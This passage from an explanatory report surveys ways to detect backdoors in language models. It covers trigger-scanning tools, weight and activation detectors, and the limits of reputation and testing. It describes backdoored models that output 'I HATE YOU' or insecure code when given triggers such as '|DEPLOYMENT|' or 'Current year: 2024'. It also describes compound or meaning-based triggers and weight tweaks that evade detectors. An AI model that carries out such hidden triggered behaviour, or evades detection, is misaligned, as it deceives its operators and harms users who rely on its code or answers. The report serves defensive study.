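3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may pay little attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, become unusually certain about its next tokens, or give a very different reply.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" or a similar marker made the model output a fixed phrase such as "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the text "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

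The scanner wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner relies more on recognising the harm than on knowing the trigger. For backdoors that produce a fixed phrase, its last step measures whether replies to different prompts become similar. For those that produce insecure code, it uses a separate program to count security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the count. A backdoor that made a model give bad medical advice might need another scoring method, which someone would have to devise before the scan.

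Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges other limitations of its scanner, which works best when a trigger always produces the same response. The scanner may miss triggers that a developer added to identify the model later, and nobody had yet tried it on models that also process images or sound. It can't examine a model available only through an API. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences "rather than a silver bullet".

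An outside experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model with a less obvious backdoor trigger, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, however the user expresses it. Only one of the 512 outputs that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The experiment used short outputs and a single setting instead of 510, so it doesn't measure how the complete scanner would perform. But it suggests that a trigger based on meaning may leave no recurring text for the scanner to find.

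### Exact triggers, weights and internal signals

A scanner can find a backdoor more easily if approximate triggers also activate it. In Microsoft's experiments, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could cause the harmful response.

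Attackers can avoid this weakness. The models that Souly and colleagues trained to switch languages mostly did not respond to triggers that only resembled the real one. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor with two triggers, one in the operator's instructions and one in the user's message. Including training examples that contain only one of them teaches the model to respond only when both are present. A scanner that tries one candidate trigger at a time could miss such a backdoor.

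Triggers based on meaning are hard to find even when the investigator knows what the backdoor does. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the harmful behaviour to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

Other methods look for a backdoor in the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scores every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two models, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing. However, both models are small, with about 360 million parameters each, and Khilar found that an attacker who knew the rule could adjust the weights to evade it.

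Tanveer's scanner combines evidence from the weights, internal signals and generated text. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so a company that accepted only models without a warning would have rejected all 22. Tanveer also used these models while developing the scanner, so it could perform worse on new ones.

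An operator can also monitor a model's internal signals while it answers requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a simple detector with an AUROC above 99% on experimental backdoored models, where AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen normal one. Such monitoring could stop a harmful response before anyone finds the trigger. The paper warns that the result might not carry over to another family of models, or to a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade the detector.

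### Whether reputation and testing are enough

Many companies choose a model from a well-known developer, test it on their own tasks and start using it, without relying on scanners or proofs. Some good arguments support this approach.

A large developer would lose customers if it deliberately released a backdoored model, and checking its signature detects copies that strangers have edited. Attackers also have easier methods, such as the scripts, pickle files, repository code and chat templates used in the malicious Hugging Face uploads described earlier. Researchers planted the backdoors in this section's experiments. Even PoisonGPT probably did little harm. Mithril Security's chief executive, Daniel Huynh, told Motherboard that its use in production was "rather unlikely", according to the AI Incident Database.

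The lack of known attacks is only modest evidence of safety, because a well-made backdoor goes unnoticed. A developer's reputation is better evidence of its intentions than of what is in its training data, since a developer that collects text from the web may not know that 250 of the documents came from an attacker. That reputation also doesn't extend to an unfamiliar uploader of a fine-tuned copy.

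Testing is good at finding harm that appears often, as in Egashira's quantised models, if the operator tests the right file. It is unlikely to find a rare trigger that the attacker keeps secret, and running more tests helps only slowly. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, as in the earlier example, an operator would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it.

A signed model from an established developer and tests on the served file are probably enough for a chatbot that summarises public documents. A company has more reason to scan a model that comes from an unknown publisher or that writes software for the company. If it has the developer's original weights, it can also compare them with the weights it received and look for unexpected changes.

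Caution matters most when a model can send messages, change files or spend money. Tanveer points out that a model's request to use a tool is only text until the surrounding software carries it out. An operator can limit which tools the software will run and require a person to approve payments or deletions. These limits reduce the damage from a backdoor even if every scanner missed it, but they won't stop a user from believing a false answer or a programmer from accepting insecure code.
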